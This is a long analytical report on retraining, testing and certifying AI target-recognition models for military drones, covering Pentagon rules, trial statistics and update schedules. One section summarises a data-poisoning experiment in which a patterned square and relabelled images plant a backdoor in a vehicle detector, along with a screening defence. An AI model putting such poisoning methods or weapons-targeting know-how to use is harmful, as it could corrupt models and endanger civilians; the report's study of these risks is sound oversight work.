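Countermeasures also stop working eventually. Todd Humphreys told RFE/RL that the striped paint would work only briefly. Soldiers paint trucks one at a time, but a new model can make the paint useless on every truck it targets.

In the illustrative model, 57 per cent of the trucks have the new paint after eight weeks. If the makers then field a targeting model that recognises it, the average painted truck has had about four weeks of protection, and the trucks painted last have had almost none. The Russians could repaint them all, but they would have to keep doing so faster than the makers could retrain and deliver the targeting model.

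Measures that hide a vehicle should last longer than those that only make it look unfamiliar, because retraining can teach a model what stripes look like but can't show it wheels that are under a net. An opponent may abandon a measure that has stopped working or become too much trouble, and an old model could then become useful again. Makers who keep earlier versions could reissue one after testing it on current footage.

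### Can the software notice that its inputs have changed?

A drone that could detect when its camera was showing unfamiliar scenes could warn the operator or refuse to attack on its own. Almansour and Tonguz (2026), in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, tested ready-made software for detecting such changes in aerial photographs. They trained models to classify scenes in one collection, then ran them on another with different places and cameras. Accuracy fell from 98 to 84 per cent for the smallest model and from 99 to 91 per cent for the largest.

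With the smallest model, the methods that judge each picture separately scored between 0.71 and 0.77 on AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen unfamiliar picture gets a higher alarm score than a familiar one. Guessing would score 0.5. When the alarm was set to be right on 95 per cent of one kind of picture, it was wrong on 83 to 88 per cent of the other, so it would be of little use in practice.

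Methods that compare a batch of 16, 32 or 64 pictures with the training pictures worked better, and larger batches generally helped more. But a drone filming at 24 frames a second needs 2.7 seconds to collect 64 frames, and at 120 kilometres an hour it covers almost 90 metres in that time. The frames would also show nearly the same stretch of road, so they would carry much less information than 64 separate photographs.

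Computing time is a smaller obstacle for the simple checks, which took 0.15 to 3.7 milliseconds per picture, though on a Tesla T4, a data-centre processor. *LAF-YOLOv10* (2026) timed detectors on the Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for robots and drones, where its own model needed 41 milliseconds per picture and a simpler one 31. A camera that records 30 frames a second leaves 33 milliseconds for each, so the simpler detector uses nearly all of that time and the other exceeds it. If the checks ran ten times slower on the small computer, the fastest would add 1.5 milliseconds and the slowest 37. The Orin Nano is probably also much faster than the computer in a $50 to $100 guidance module.

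Software is better at recognising a bad picture. Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds*, added a small branch to a detector and trained it to respond to blur, noise and compression. On artificially damaged pictures, the branch scored an AUROC of 0.89 for the mildest damage and 0.97 for the worst, while the detectors' own confidence scores reached at most 0.78. It did worse in real weather, scoring 0.69 for heavy snow, 0.77 for dense fog and 0.79 for heavy rain on one set of driving pictures. Training with simulated weather raised these scores to 0.72, 0.82 and 0.87.

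This method could detect that fog had made a drone's camera unreliable, but Becker and colleagues say it doesn't address changes in the content of the scene, so it probably wouldn't react to new paint on a truck in clear weather. A check of the whole image would also have difficulty detecting paint, since a truck at 500 metres fills perhaps 30 of the 300,000 pixels in a small video frame. The check could raise an alarm about the first snow, which may be harmless, and miss the paint. The detector's confidence scores don't help either when it misses the truck completely, because there is then no detection to score.

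Developers on the ground have more time and computing power, but input statistics are a poor guide to accuracy there too. In the malware-family study, the measures of change had a correlation of only about 0.2 with the next period's change in accuracy, where 1 would be a perfect prediction. With two-week periods instead of two-month ones, the best average correlation was 0.11.

The more reliable method is to have people label fresh footage and compare their labels with the model's output, but this also takes a fair amount of data. If the model finds 60 of 100 newly filmed trucks, its true rate could be about 50 to 70 per cent. A drop from 70 to 60 per cent, which takes just under three weeks in the illustrative model, could go unnoticed unless people label several hundred trucks.

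## What does certification of a targeting model test, and how much testing is enough?

When developers retrain a model that has become less effective, certification is the set of formal tests and reviews used to decide whether the new version is fit to use. The American rules are more detailed than most public rules, but they set no maximum failure rate for targeting models. How much testing is enough depends on the statistics and on how serious a mistake would be.

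### Which weapons the American rules cover

The US rules are in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* dates the first version to November 2012. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered an update within 90 days and yearly reviews after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* dates the memorandum to 5 June, so the update was due by 3 September. The 2023 version still appears to be the latest public text.

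The directive sorts weapons by who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected, though its software may search for, prioritise and track targets and steer the weapon. An autonomous weapon can select and attack targets on its own once somebody has activated it, even if a person is watching and could stop it.

Operator-locked tracking counts as semi-autonomous, because the pilot picks the truck. A drone with automatic target recognition can belong to either category, depending on how its crew uses it. If the software flags a truck and a person selects it for attack, the weapon is semi-autonomous. If the crew sends the drone to attack any truck it finds, the weapon is autonomous, because under the definitions an operator can't "select" a whole class of targets, such as a model of tank. The directive doesn't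 cover munitions that an operator steers by hand, for example over a wire, so it probably excludes an FPV drone that a pilot flies over optical fibre until impact.

Autonomous weapons normally need a senior review before formal development and another before fielding. At each review, two under secretaries of defence and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the weapon, though one of the under secretaries is different the second time. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, as are some supervised systems that defend bases, vehicles or drones against objects such as incoming missiles. The exemption for supervised systems may cover many interceptor drones.

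The deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The waiver doesn't cover the directive's section on testing, so a weapon that skips the review must still be tested. *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, a legislative text in the AGORA archive of AI laws and policies, provides for official notice of such waivers.

CSIS argues in *Defining Autonomy* that software that combines sensor data and chooses targets should count as a weapon system in its own right. This matters for certification when recognition happens off the drone. If a ground server mistakes a bus for a truck and passes on the coordinates, testing the drone alone would not reveal the error.

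### What the tests have to show

Under the directive, semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons must go through verification, which checks that a system meets its specification, and validation, which checks that it does the job its users need. Together with realistic trials, these must provide "sufficient confidence" that the weapon works against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". The definition of failure includes losses caused by jamming, spoofing and decoys, so a drone that attacks a plywood decoy launcher has failed even if its code worked as its developers intended.

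The weapon also has to finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it has to break off or ask the operator what to do. A jammed drone that has lost its link can't ask, so it has to break off to comply, and testers would need to check that it does.

Tests of a system that uses AI also have to confirm that developers can rapidly reprogram its algorithms on new data, though the directive doesn't define "rapidly". Before fielding, the senior officials have to verify that this is fast enough to correct unintended behaviour in time. The Pentagon's certification therefore also covers ground crews, data collection and retraining. A maker with an excellent model could fail this requirement if it had no way to replace the model.

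The 2012 version of the directive required measures to "ensure" such performance, while the 2023 version requires sufficient confidence in it. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, calls this a softer requirement. The wording is softer, but the 2023 section on testing still uses "ensure", a standard that no finite number of tests could meet. Deciding what counts as sufficient is harder. The directive sensibly ties the standard to the possible consequences of an unintended attack, but it leaves each programme to set its own numerical threshold.

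The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, sets more specific standards. In December 2024 it issued DoD Manual 5000.101, on operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. In operational tests, ordinary troops use a system under conditions close to combat, after its developers have finished their own trials.

### Which software changes reopen the review

A modified version of an approved autonomous weapon needs a new senior review if it differs so substantially from the approved version that it falls outside the scope of the approval. The differences that count are in its algorithms, missions, environments and targets, and in the countermeasures its makers expect from the opponent. The Department of Defense doesn't define "substantially", but a working group of officials can advise on doubtful cases.

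The table applies these rules to some typical changes. The middle column is an interpretation, except in the third row, where the text is explicit.

| Change | New senior review? | New tests? |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain the model on new footage of target classes it already knows | Probably not, if the approval foresaw such camouflage | Yes |
| Add soldiers to a model that recognised only vehicles | Probably, because the targets differ | Yes |
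| Let an operator-locked tracker choose targets itself | Yes, unless an exemption for defensive or non-lethal systems applies | Yes |
| Use an approved drone in a very different region | Probably, if the approval did not cover it | Probably |
| Correct a menu on the operator's screen | No | Yes, mostly with automated tools |

Any change after the first operational tests requires retesting to show that it hasn't weakened critical safety features. The amount of retesting depends on what the change does. Engineers describe a weapon by its operating states, such as searching, tracking and diving, and the permitted moves between them. If a new version allows a new move, such as diving before a person has confirmed the target, the test office can require operational tests of the whole system again.

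Retraining leaves the drone's states and the permitted moves between them unchanged, but it can make the drone switch from searching to tracking much more readily. A reviewer who looked only at the code might see no change, since the new behaviour comes entirely from the parameters. A Pentagon instruction in force since 8 September 2026 covers a related problem, the use of AI to write and test software. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, a person has to approve AI-written changes to safety-critical functions, and teams that use AI to write or test software have to record the models, versions and significant datasets. A similar record for targeting models would show which footage each version was trained on.

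The directive's rule on new senior reviews applies to modified weapons, which leaves a gap when countermeasures change. A frozen model keeps its approval when the enemy uses an unfamiliar camouflage net, because nobody has modified the model. A retrained version that could cope with the net may need a new review. The main protection is a duty to monitor weapons in service and order more tests when the environment changes, but if monitoring is weak, keeping an outdated model can be easier than replacing it.

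The White House memorandum also requires contracts or other means to prevent suppliers from materially modifying an AI system that US forces depend on unless the government knows and approves. A supplier could not secretly install a new model, but whether weekly retraining counts as a material modification would again be a matter of interpretation.

### Legal review and the British rules

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires a state to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon in some or all circumstances. Britain, Ukraine and Russia have all joined the protocol. The United States has not, but the 2023 directive requires legal reviews for modifying a weapon as well as buying one.

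Article 36 doesn't mention software or updates, but the International Committee of the Red Cross advises states to review existing weapons again after modifications that change how they work. By that standard, a corrected battery warning doesn't require a new legal review, while a tracker that begins to choose its own targets clearly does. It is less clear whether a retrained recognition model requires one.

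One of the lawyers' main questions is whether soldiers can direct the weapon at a specific military target. When an operator locks the tracker onto a target, much of the answer depends on that operator. When a model searches for targets by itself, the answer depends on how often the software mistakes a bus for a military truck, and in which surroundings. A lawyer can't judge that without test results, and an error rate measured on empty roads would be a poor guide to the rate in a town. The protocol leaves states to organise these reviews themselves, and they seldom publish them.

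Britain's defence ministry published its rules on dependable AI, JSP 936, in November 2024. They cover AI projects across the ministry throughout a system's life, including its use. Each major part of the ministry has to name a senior officer responsible for AI, and projects with greater ethical risk need approval from more senior people. The rules mostly settle who has to consider which risks, so a project team still has to work out how many tests it needs.

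### Codification in Ukraine

Ukraine uses a shorter route for drones. The defence ministry "codifies" a product by giving it a NATO-style stock number, so that the state can order, store and supply it. In wartime it has combined this with a simplified admission to service, based mainly on the maker's documents and on trials of whether the product meets its own specification. This process can show that a drone has the range and payload its maker claims, but it isn't designed to measure how often a recognition model misses a truck under a new camouflage net or mistakes a civilian van for a military one.

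It is also unclear whether a maker has to return to the ministry with every software version. NATO stock numbers identify supplies by their form, fit and function. A drone with a retrained model looks the same, fits the same launcher and does the same job, so it could keep its number while its behaviour changed. That would make rapid updates easy, but a brigade couldn't tell from the number which model a drone carries.

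The Brave1 trial in September 2026 tested guidance more directly, but it required only two hits in three attempts. Even three hits in three attempts are consistent, at the 95 per cent confidence level, with a failure rate of up to 63 per cent. With two hits and a miss, that upper limit rises to 86 per cent. The trial was a reasonable way to exclude products that didn't work, but it could not show that any product was reliable.

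There is a good case for this light procedure for operator-locked tracking. A person chooses each target, units see quickly whether the drones hit, and products that disappoint them lose customers. Combat use therefore serves as a large, continuous test. Combat use reveals much less about software that selects targets itself, because a truck the software overlooks goes unrecorded, and a strike on the wrong vehicle may go unrecognised if nobody films it. As Ukrainian drones come closer to searching on their own, the ministry can rely less on combat experience in place of tests.

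### What 300 clean trials prove

Suppose a model wrongly flags harmless vehicles 1 per cent of the time. The chance that it handles 300 independent cases without a mistake is 0.99^300, or 4.9 per cent. If testers do see 300 clean trials, they can therefore rule out a failure rate of 1 per cent or more with 95 per cent confidence. In general, the highest failure rate p that n clean trials leave open satisfies

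(1 − p)^n = 0.05

For small p, the solution is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. About 3,000 trials without a failure support a claim of "under 0.1 per cent", and lowering the bound tenfold takes ten times as many trials. The researchers who stuck printed decals on model vehicles used the same equation to get an upper bound of 13.3 per cent from 21 photographs.

The 95 per cent describes the test, not any particular model. A model that fails exactly 1 per cent of the time will still pass about one such test in 20 without a failure, by luck. A maker who submitted 14 such models would have an even chance of at least one passing. Testers should therefore know how many earlier versions failed the test.

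Requiring a perfect result also rejects many good models. A model with a true failure rate of 0.5 per cent, half the limit, has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 300 trials without a failure. Testers can allow a failure or two if they run more trials.

| Failures allowed | Trials needed for "under 1%" | Trials needed for "under 0.1%" | Chance that a model ten times better than the limit passes |
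|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 3,000 | 74% |
| 1 | 470 | 4,700 | 92% |
| 2 | 630 | 6,300 | 97% |

If each trial used up a $450 drone, 300 trials would cost $135,000 and 3,000 would cost $1.35 million. Time may be the tighter limit, since a range that manages 20 flights a day needs 15 days for 300 trials and 150 days for 3,000. Testers can save drones by flying past the objects without diving, or by replaying recorded video that was not used to train the model.

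The number of trials needed depends on the kind of error. Measuring how often a model misses targets takes relatively few. If it finds 80 of 100 trucks, its true rate is probably within eight points of 80 per cent, which is precise enough to decide whether the drone is worth using. Testers don't need to show that it misses fewer than one truck in 1,000, because unguided drones would often have missed the same trucks.

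False alarms are different because a searching drone has many chances to make them. In the earlier example, its camera passed over 900 sheds, haystacks and wrecks. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent per object, it would have a 59 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. To show that fewer than one flight in 100 produces a false alarm, testers need 300 flights without one, each over 900 harmless objects, or 270,000 objects in all. Weapons that search without a person therefore need the most testing, and a tracker whose pilot has already looked at the target needs the least.

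### Why 3,000 frames may be ten trials

The equation assumes that the trials are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't help predict the next. Frames from the same video are far from independent, because they show the same truck in nearly the same view.

Suppose testers film ten trucks for 300 frames each and the model finds the truck in all 3,000 frames. If each frame counts as a separate trial, the upper limit on the miss rate is below 0.1 per cent. If the frames of each truck always succeed or fail together, the testers have run only ten trials, and the upper limit is 26 per cent. Frames of the same scene are usually partly correlated, so statisticians use that correlation to estimate the effective number of trials. This is the total number of frames divided by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of frames per scene and r is their correlation. With 300 frames per truck and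 a correlation of only 0.1, the 3,000 frames are equivalent to about 97 independent ones.

Testing a model on an eleventh truck on another road adds far more information than testing it on extra frames of the first ten. Likewise, a hundred passes over one vehicle on one test range mostly measure how the model handles that vehicle on that range.

### Countermeasures missing from the test

A test with no misses supports a claim only about conditions like those in the test. If the model finds all 300 test vehicles but none of them had a camouflage net, the result puts no upper limit on its miss rate for netted vehicles. If 30 of the 300 had nets, the miss rate for netted vehicles is below 9.5 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, compared with below 1 per cent for the full mix of vehicles.

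In the Dutch camouflage experiment, 141 test photographs showed vehicles under netting. Even if a detector had identified all of them correctly, the result would support only a claim that its error rate was under 2.1 per cent. To show an error rate under 1 per cent separately for foliage, netting, multi-spectral covers, paint and decoys, testers need 1,500 trials without an error. Testing in both summer and winter doubles that to 3,000. Testing combinations, such as a net over a painted truck, multiplies the number again.

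A low average false-alarm rate can also hide a dangerously high rate for one type of vehicle. Suppose a model wrongly flags ordinary vehicles 0.1 per cent of the time and civilian tipper trucks 20 per cent of the time, perhaps because its makers retrained it on army trucks in civilian colours. A test of 300 harmless vehicles that includes two tippers has a 47 per cent chance of showing no false alarm. The overall rate for that mixture is about 0.23 per cent, so the claim "under 1 per cent" is true, but the drone would still flag one in five civilian tippers on a road to a quarry.

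Ordinary sampling assumes that future cases resemble the test cases, but an opponent tries to make them differ in ways that cause the model to fail. The directive's requirement about adaptive adversaries implies that testers need people who play the opponent and try new nets, paint and dummies on the model. Such a team can discover a weakness within days, but its findings don't give a failure rate because it picks cases in which it expects the model to fail. Testers also need random trials, which are the only ones that allow the 3/n calculation.

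A certificate also becomes outdated. In the illustrative model of decay, a test result from the first week would have been accurate at the time but of little use by the twelfth.

### How long reviews take

The directive sets no time limit for a senior review, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published how long any completed one took. The recent American figures are targets, and they concern weapons against drones. On 28 September 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memorandum to speed up their approval. A department release reproduced in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty* gives these targets:

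| Step | Target |
|---|---|
| Permission to operate a system that has passed its tests | Days or weeks, down from months |
| Legal review | Generally 10 days after the necessary information arrives |
| Reply to a request | 30 days, after which the requester notifies the secretary's office |

Under the memorandum, the armed services may not repeat a weapons safety review of the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk. Like the directive's "substantially differ", this wording leaves doubt about retraining. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that officials will also issue interim or time-limited approvals when tests point to low or manageable risk. A time limit suits frozen models because someone must re-examine the model when the approval expires.

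Hegseth reissued the counter-drone guidance on 5 November. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reports that officials must record any delay or refusal as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the counter-drone task force. This is partly justified, because a base without working defences is in danger while the paperwork continues. Delay also matters for a targeting model. In the decay example, its hit rate would fall by between five and six percentage points during a ten-day review and by about 30 during a three-month one. But a false alarm over an American base and one over a Ukrainian road have different consequences, and officials who have to justify every refusal may approve things they would otherwise have questioned. The memorandum does not change existing rules on how forces may use the systems or authorise any breach of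 the law.

### Fewer testers, faster fielding

In May 2025 Hegseth cut the operational test office to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, about half its previous size. The office writes the standards for retesting changed software and approves the test plans of major programmes, so it now has fewer people to handle each change. Automated tests can do some of this work, but people still have to decide which new camouflage nets and decoys to include.

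The Pentagon is reorganising how it buys autonomous weapons. According to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, a memorandum of 30 September 2026 assigned a small office to try out a new buying process that emphasises rapid testing and fielding, and to prepare a command for autonomous warfare by October 2027. A Senate bill would create a similar command with its own operational test authority. The Army, Navy and Air Force already have their own test organisations, but a command whose purpose is to field autonomous weapons would have a stake in the results of the tests.

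More weapons may soon need the senior review. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, covers a targeting doctrine revised in April 2026 that describes future systems in which AI initiates actions while people monitor them. Under the 2023 definitions, a weapon that selects and attacks targets this way is autonomous, even if a person is watching. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. If it starts to, drones now exempt as semi-autonomous would need both rounds of review, unless the pending update alters the definitions. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues for updating those definitions without replacing them.

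The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, surveyed officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, among them systems that identify targets. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four of the ten said their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. Ten projects are too few to represent all 300, and some were at an early stage.

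The division that teaches these principles had filled three of its 10 posts by February 2026. According to The Vanguard USA's *GAO*, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's plan for responsible AI were unfinished in April, and the council that coordinates the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. The principles are guidance, but the directive makes monitoring a condition for fielding an autonomous weapon after a senior review. For a frozen model, monitoring may be more useful than another 1,000 trials before fielding, because only monitoring can catch a countermeasure that appears after the tests.

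## Can a model be updated every week and still be tested in depth?

A maker can release a new model every week and test each one for four weeks, but it must keep four versions in test at once, and each release is four weeks old when it enters service. In the illustrative decay model, protection spreads to a tenth of the unprotected targets each week. A freshly trained targeting model hits 70 per cent of its targets, while one that has spent four weeks in testing hits about 56 per cent when it enters service. The table follows each version through the weeks in which crews use it. Ages are counted from the end of training, so they exclude the time needed to collect footage.

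| Schedule | Age of the model in use | Average hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| New version every week, no tests | 0 to 1 week | 68% |
| New version every week, one week of tests | 1 to 2 weeks | 64% |
| New version every week, four weeks of tests | 4 to 5 weeks | 55% |
| New version every four weeks, four weeks of tests | 4 to 8 weeks | 51% |

Four weeks of testing means about 130 fewer hits in every 1,000 launches, and one week means about 40 fewer. If protection spread at only 2 per cent a week, four weeks of testing would mean about 30 fewer.

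Nobody can make a similar estimate of the harm from skipping the tests, because without them nobody knows at release how often the model picks the wrong target. Suppose each drone searches on its own and passes five civilian vehicles before it reaches a truck. If the model wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of civilian vehicles, about 5 of 1,000 drones will attack one. At 1 per cent, about 49 will, and at 5 per cent, about 226.

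On the test range in the earlier example, three days without a false alarm are enough to rule out the version with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, while the 1 per cent version takes 15 days. Three days of testing lower the hit rate by less than two points, so the worst versions can be caught with the smallest loss.

### Regressions behind a better average

Suppose an old model finds 80 of 100 test trucks and its replacement finds 85. The new model may have gained ten trucks and lost five that the old one found. Researchers call those five regressions negative flips. Papers define the negative flip rate in two ways, dividing the five either by all 100 trucks, which gives 5 per cent, or by the 80 that the old model found, which gives 6.25 per cent. The average score doesn't show these losses, which matter if all five trucks are rocket launchers under nets.

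The best measurements come from malware detection, where opponents also adapt. In *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection*, Ghiani, Angioni and colleagues (2025) updated detectors with successive three-month batches of apps. After each update, they counted the malware that the previous version had caught and the new one missed, and the harmless apps that the new one flagged for the first time. The table shows average results for a small neural network tested on past and current apps from a set of 75,000 dating from 2017 to 2019.

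| How the detector learned from each new batch | Malware found | Malware lost at an update | Harmless apps newly flagged at an update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the new batch only | 84.0% | 3.2% | 0.48% |
| New batch only, with a penalty for regressions | 83.7% | 1.1% | 0.13% |
| Trained on the new batch and all earlier ones | 87.1% | 1.2% | 0.23% |

During training, the software compares the new model's output with the old model's on every example and penalises the difference, most heavily where the old model was right. This cut regressions by two thirds with almost no loss in detection. On a second, larger collection, the same penalty lowered the share of malware found from 84.9 to 81.3 per cent, because a model that has to stay close to its predecessor also learns less.

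A drone maker can avoid much of the problem more simply, by retraining on old and new footage together. This is usually feasible because the recognition models on cheap drones are small, whereas antivirus companies receive too many new files to retrain on everything each time. A team that trains only on last week's footage to save time would be in the situation shown in the first row of the table.

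Adding a new class to a model is riskier than adding pictures of existing classes. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) finds that negative flips, where the new model gets wrong what the old one got right, are most likely when the number of classes grows. When Ghiani and colleagues' detectors had to learn ten new malware families at each step, the regression rate peaked at about 10 per cent with one common training method and 19 per cent with another. A release that teaches a model to recognise "decoy launcher" as well as "launcher" therefore needs more checking than one that only adds winter pictures of launchers.

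Developers can't easily predict which cases an update will break. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) looked for warning signs in language models and found none that worked everywhere. Language models differ greatly from truck detectors, but the result supports rerunning every old test case after each update.

### Training for last week's countermeasure

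An update can also improve detection of one appearance while worsening detection of another, without anyone noticing. The Dutch camouflage experiment found such a trade-off between multi-spectral covers and camouflage in general. In the fog experiment by Levy Birkental and colleagues, the fog-trained detector was much better in fog, but in clear air the share of its detections that were wrong rose from 2.9 to 5.4 per cent, and the share of drones it missed rose from 8.1 to 10.4 per cent. They describe the loss as mainly extra false detections, though by these figures the two errors grew by similar amounts.

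Whether such a trade is worthwhile depends on how common the new condition is. The fog-trained detector gained 32 points of mAP in moderate fog and lost about 5 in clear air. By that score, it is the better choice only if more than about 14 per cent of flights are in moderate fog.

The same arithmetic applies to paint. If a new version gains 32 points on striped trucks and loses 5 on plain ones, it does more harm than good until about one truck in seven has stripes. If the paint spreads to a tenth of the remaining trucks each week, reaching that share takes a week and a half. At 2 per cent a week it takes seven and a half weeks, so a maker who releases the new version in the first week makes the drones worse for more than a month.

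Keeping old footage in the training data protects mainly against old tricks. Old pictures of netted trucks may help if the nets come back, but they help little against new tricks. In the malware experiment, a detector trained on everything was clearly better on past and current apps than one trained on only the newest batch. On current and future apps, the two had almost identical F1 scores, 82.7 for both on one collection and 75.8 against 75.1 on the other.

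Scores also vary by chance between training runs. For one of the detectors that Stein and colleagues repaired, the score on multi-spectral camouflage had a standard deviation of 6.4 points between runs, larger than many of the gains developers hope for from an update. A team that trains once a week and ships the result will sometimes ship a model that is worse by chance, or mistake a lucky run for an improvement.

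### Footage staged by the opponent

Opponents control much of what a drone films, so they have a way to influence training. Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues (2025) tested a related attack in *AutoDetect* at TNO, the institute that ran the camouflage experiment. They collected 1,456 pictures of civilian cars, military trucks and tanks. They added a small patterned square to part of the training set and changed the labels there to "military truck". A detector trained on these pictures should report a military truck wherever the square appears.

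| Share of training pictures altered | Highest success rate of the attack | The same detector's F1 score on unaltered pictures |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 94.9 |
| 20% | 10.0% | 87.9 |
| 30% | 39.4% | 79.9 |
| 40% | 49.5% | 69.1 |

The figures are for one detector, YOLOv10, at whichever size of square worked best. Another detector reached 52 per cent with 40 per cent of the pictures altered. The attack required altering a large share of the training set, and it visibly damaged the model. The altered detectors also mislabelled many objects in ordinary pictures as military trucks, often at the same rate as in pictures with the square. The wrong labels may therefore have caused more of the damage than the square did.

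That is partly reassuring, because even a short test on ordinary pictures would reveal a 15-point drop in a detector's F1 score. A maker who skipped the test would release a model that falsely detects military trucks in many places.

This attack assumes that somebody can change the labels. An opponent in the field can only arrange what the camera records and hope that the labellers get it wrong, for example by labelling a convincing dummy as a real launcher. A model can also learn something false from correct labels. If a new marking appears only on dummies for a while, the model can learn that the marking means "fake". The TNO experiment did not test either case.

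Staged footage should be hardest to spot in the first week after a new disguise appears. The collection at Avengers Labs is far too large for an opponent to distort much, but the first pictures of a new disguise may come from a handful of trucks on one road. If the opponent put those trucks there to be filmed, everything the model learns about the disguise will be wrong. Waiting for examples from several places, or for a wreck that shows what was under the paint, is a good defence, but it uses up the time that weekly updates are meant to save.

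Software can screen the pictures for some kinds of tampering. Liezenga and colleagues trained a program to reconstruct ordinary photographs and flagged any picture with a region it reconstructed badly. This separated the altered military pictures from the unaltered ones with an AUROC of 0.94. But the program detects squares blended into photographs, and a photograph of a dummy standing in a real field has no such square.

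### A missed truck and a civilian bus

If a targeting model misses a truck, the truck delivers its load and the owner loses the drone, which for a Hornet costs $6,000, RFE/RL reports. Mistaking a civilian vehicle for a truck is worse, because the drone then probably kills the people inside. The Hornet campaign runs this risk because the roads it targets also carry civilian traffic.

Suppose a model's score were the true probability p that an object is a military truck. Let B be the benefit of hitting a truck and H the harm of hitting a civilian vehicle. Attacking does more good than harm on average only if pB is greater than (1 − p)H, which means

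p > H / (B + H)

If the harm counts ten times as much as the benefit, the drone should attack only above a probability of 0.91. If it counts a hundred times as much, the limit is 0.99. (The law of war doesn't let commanders settle the matter by such a sum alone, but the sum shows which way the threshold should move.)

A detector's score is not a true probability, and retraining changes how likely a detection with a given score is to be correct. A score of 0.9 might mean 95 per cent certainty in one version and 80 per cent in the next. A threshold carefully tested on the old model can therefore be too low for the new one, even if it hasn't changed. The threshold has to be set again after each weekly update, which requires pictures of civilian vehicles.

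De Cubber's example of military and school buses raises the question of whether a model that copes better with camouflage also mistakes more civilian vehicles for military ones. It may well, because training on partly hidden trucks teaches a model to recognise a truck from half its outline, and half the outline of an army Ural looks much like half that of a civilian one. In the fog experiment, training on degraded pictures also raised the share of false detections in good conditions.

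The public experiments can't show how often a detector would mistake a civilian truck or bus for a military vehicle. The Dutch camouflage test contained only military vehicles. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (2026) included civilian cars and buses, but merged them with tanks and army trucks into a single "vehicle" class so that it could test models trained on civilian pictures. Mistaking a bus for a tank therefore didn't lower a detector's score. The pictures in the poisoning experiment had a class for civilian cars but none for civilian trucks or buses, the civilian vehicles most like military ones.

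Broader training need not make a model more likely to mistake civilian vehicles for targets if it includes them as a separate class. A model with only the classes "truck" and "background" has to label a school bus as one of the two, while a model with a bus class can label it correctly. ZIR already separates civilian cars and minivans from trucks, but CSIS lists these civilian vehicles among ZIR's target types and doesn't say whether the software uses the distinction to spare them. Both armies also drive civilian cars, so the class alone wouldn't show who is inside.

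### The case for speed

*A perspective on civilian-to-defence research transfer to SDD* (2026), a white paper on software-defined defence (weapons whose abilities change mainly through software), makes the practical argument for speed. It holds that a system that must be certified from scratch after every patch "cannot keep pace with weekly updates". Brave1's claim of constant adaptation relies on a similar assumption. Hegseth's order that officials record a delayed approval as a "risk of inaction" applies the same reasoning to defence against drones.

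The best argument for frequent updates is that keeping a well-tested model in service for another month is also risky. An outdated model can miss trucks, and each one that gets through carries shells or soldiers to the front. It can also raise more false alarms. Zvook's frozen sound detector, for example, gave a larger share of false alarms on the spring recordings than on the winter ones. A targeting model that meets a new season or a new road may start to flag things it used to ignore. Crews who see it missing trucks may also lower the confidence threshold, which causes more false alarms.

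This argument is strongest when the update corrects a known fault and weakest when it chases a countermeasure that few vehicles have yet.

### The case for depth

*Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) examines the Pentagon's route for buying software and warns of "procedural flattening", in which the teams in charge may treat a material change to a model as an ordinary software update and skip the more demanding checks the model needs. De Cubber's insistence on tightly constrained targeting is consistent with this position, although he was discussing what a model learns, not how often it changes.

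The best argument for testing in depth is that every drone carries the same model. If one pilot in 20 tends to confuse civilian tipper trucks with army trucks, only that pilot's flights are affected, and a colleague may point out the mistake. An updated model with the same tendency brings it to every drone as soon as the update is installed, and the crews have no reason to suspect a pattern because each sees only its own flights.

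Releasing more often does not by itself increase the time people are exposed to a faulty model. Suppose one release in 20 has a serious fault that nobody notices, and the next release happens to remove it. A maker with 52 releases a year sends out 2.6 faulty versions on average, each in use for one week. A maker with 13 releases sends out 0.65, each in use for four weeks. Both expose people to a faulty model for an average of 2.6 weeks a year. That time depends on the chance of a fault in each release, which hurried work raises, and on whether the next version removes the fault. A fault that nobody knows about can easily survive into the next version, because the same footage goes into both.

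### Human selection, and what is left of it without a link

Many in the industry would say that a model can be updated as often as its makers like, provided a person chooses each target. Brave1 takes this position, and its spokesman told RFE/RL that AI "may help at certain parts of the process". Quantum Systems, a German company with more than 500 reconnaissance drones in Ukraine, told CSIS that final decisions should stay under direct human control even as its recognition software improves.

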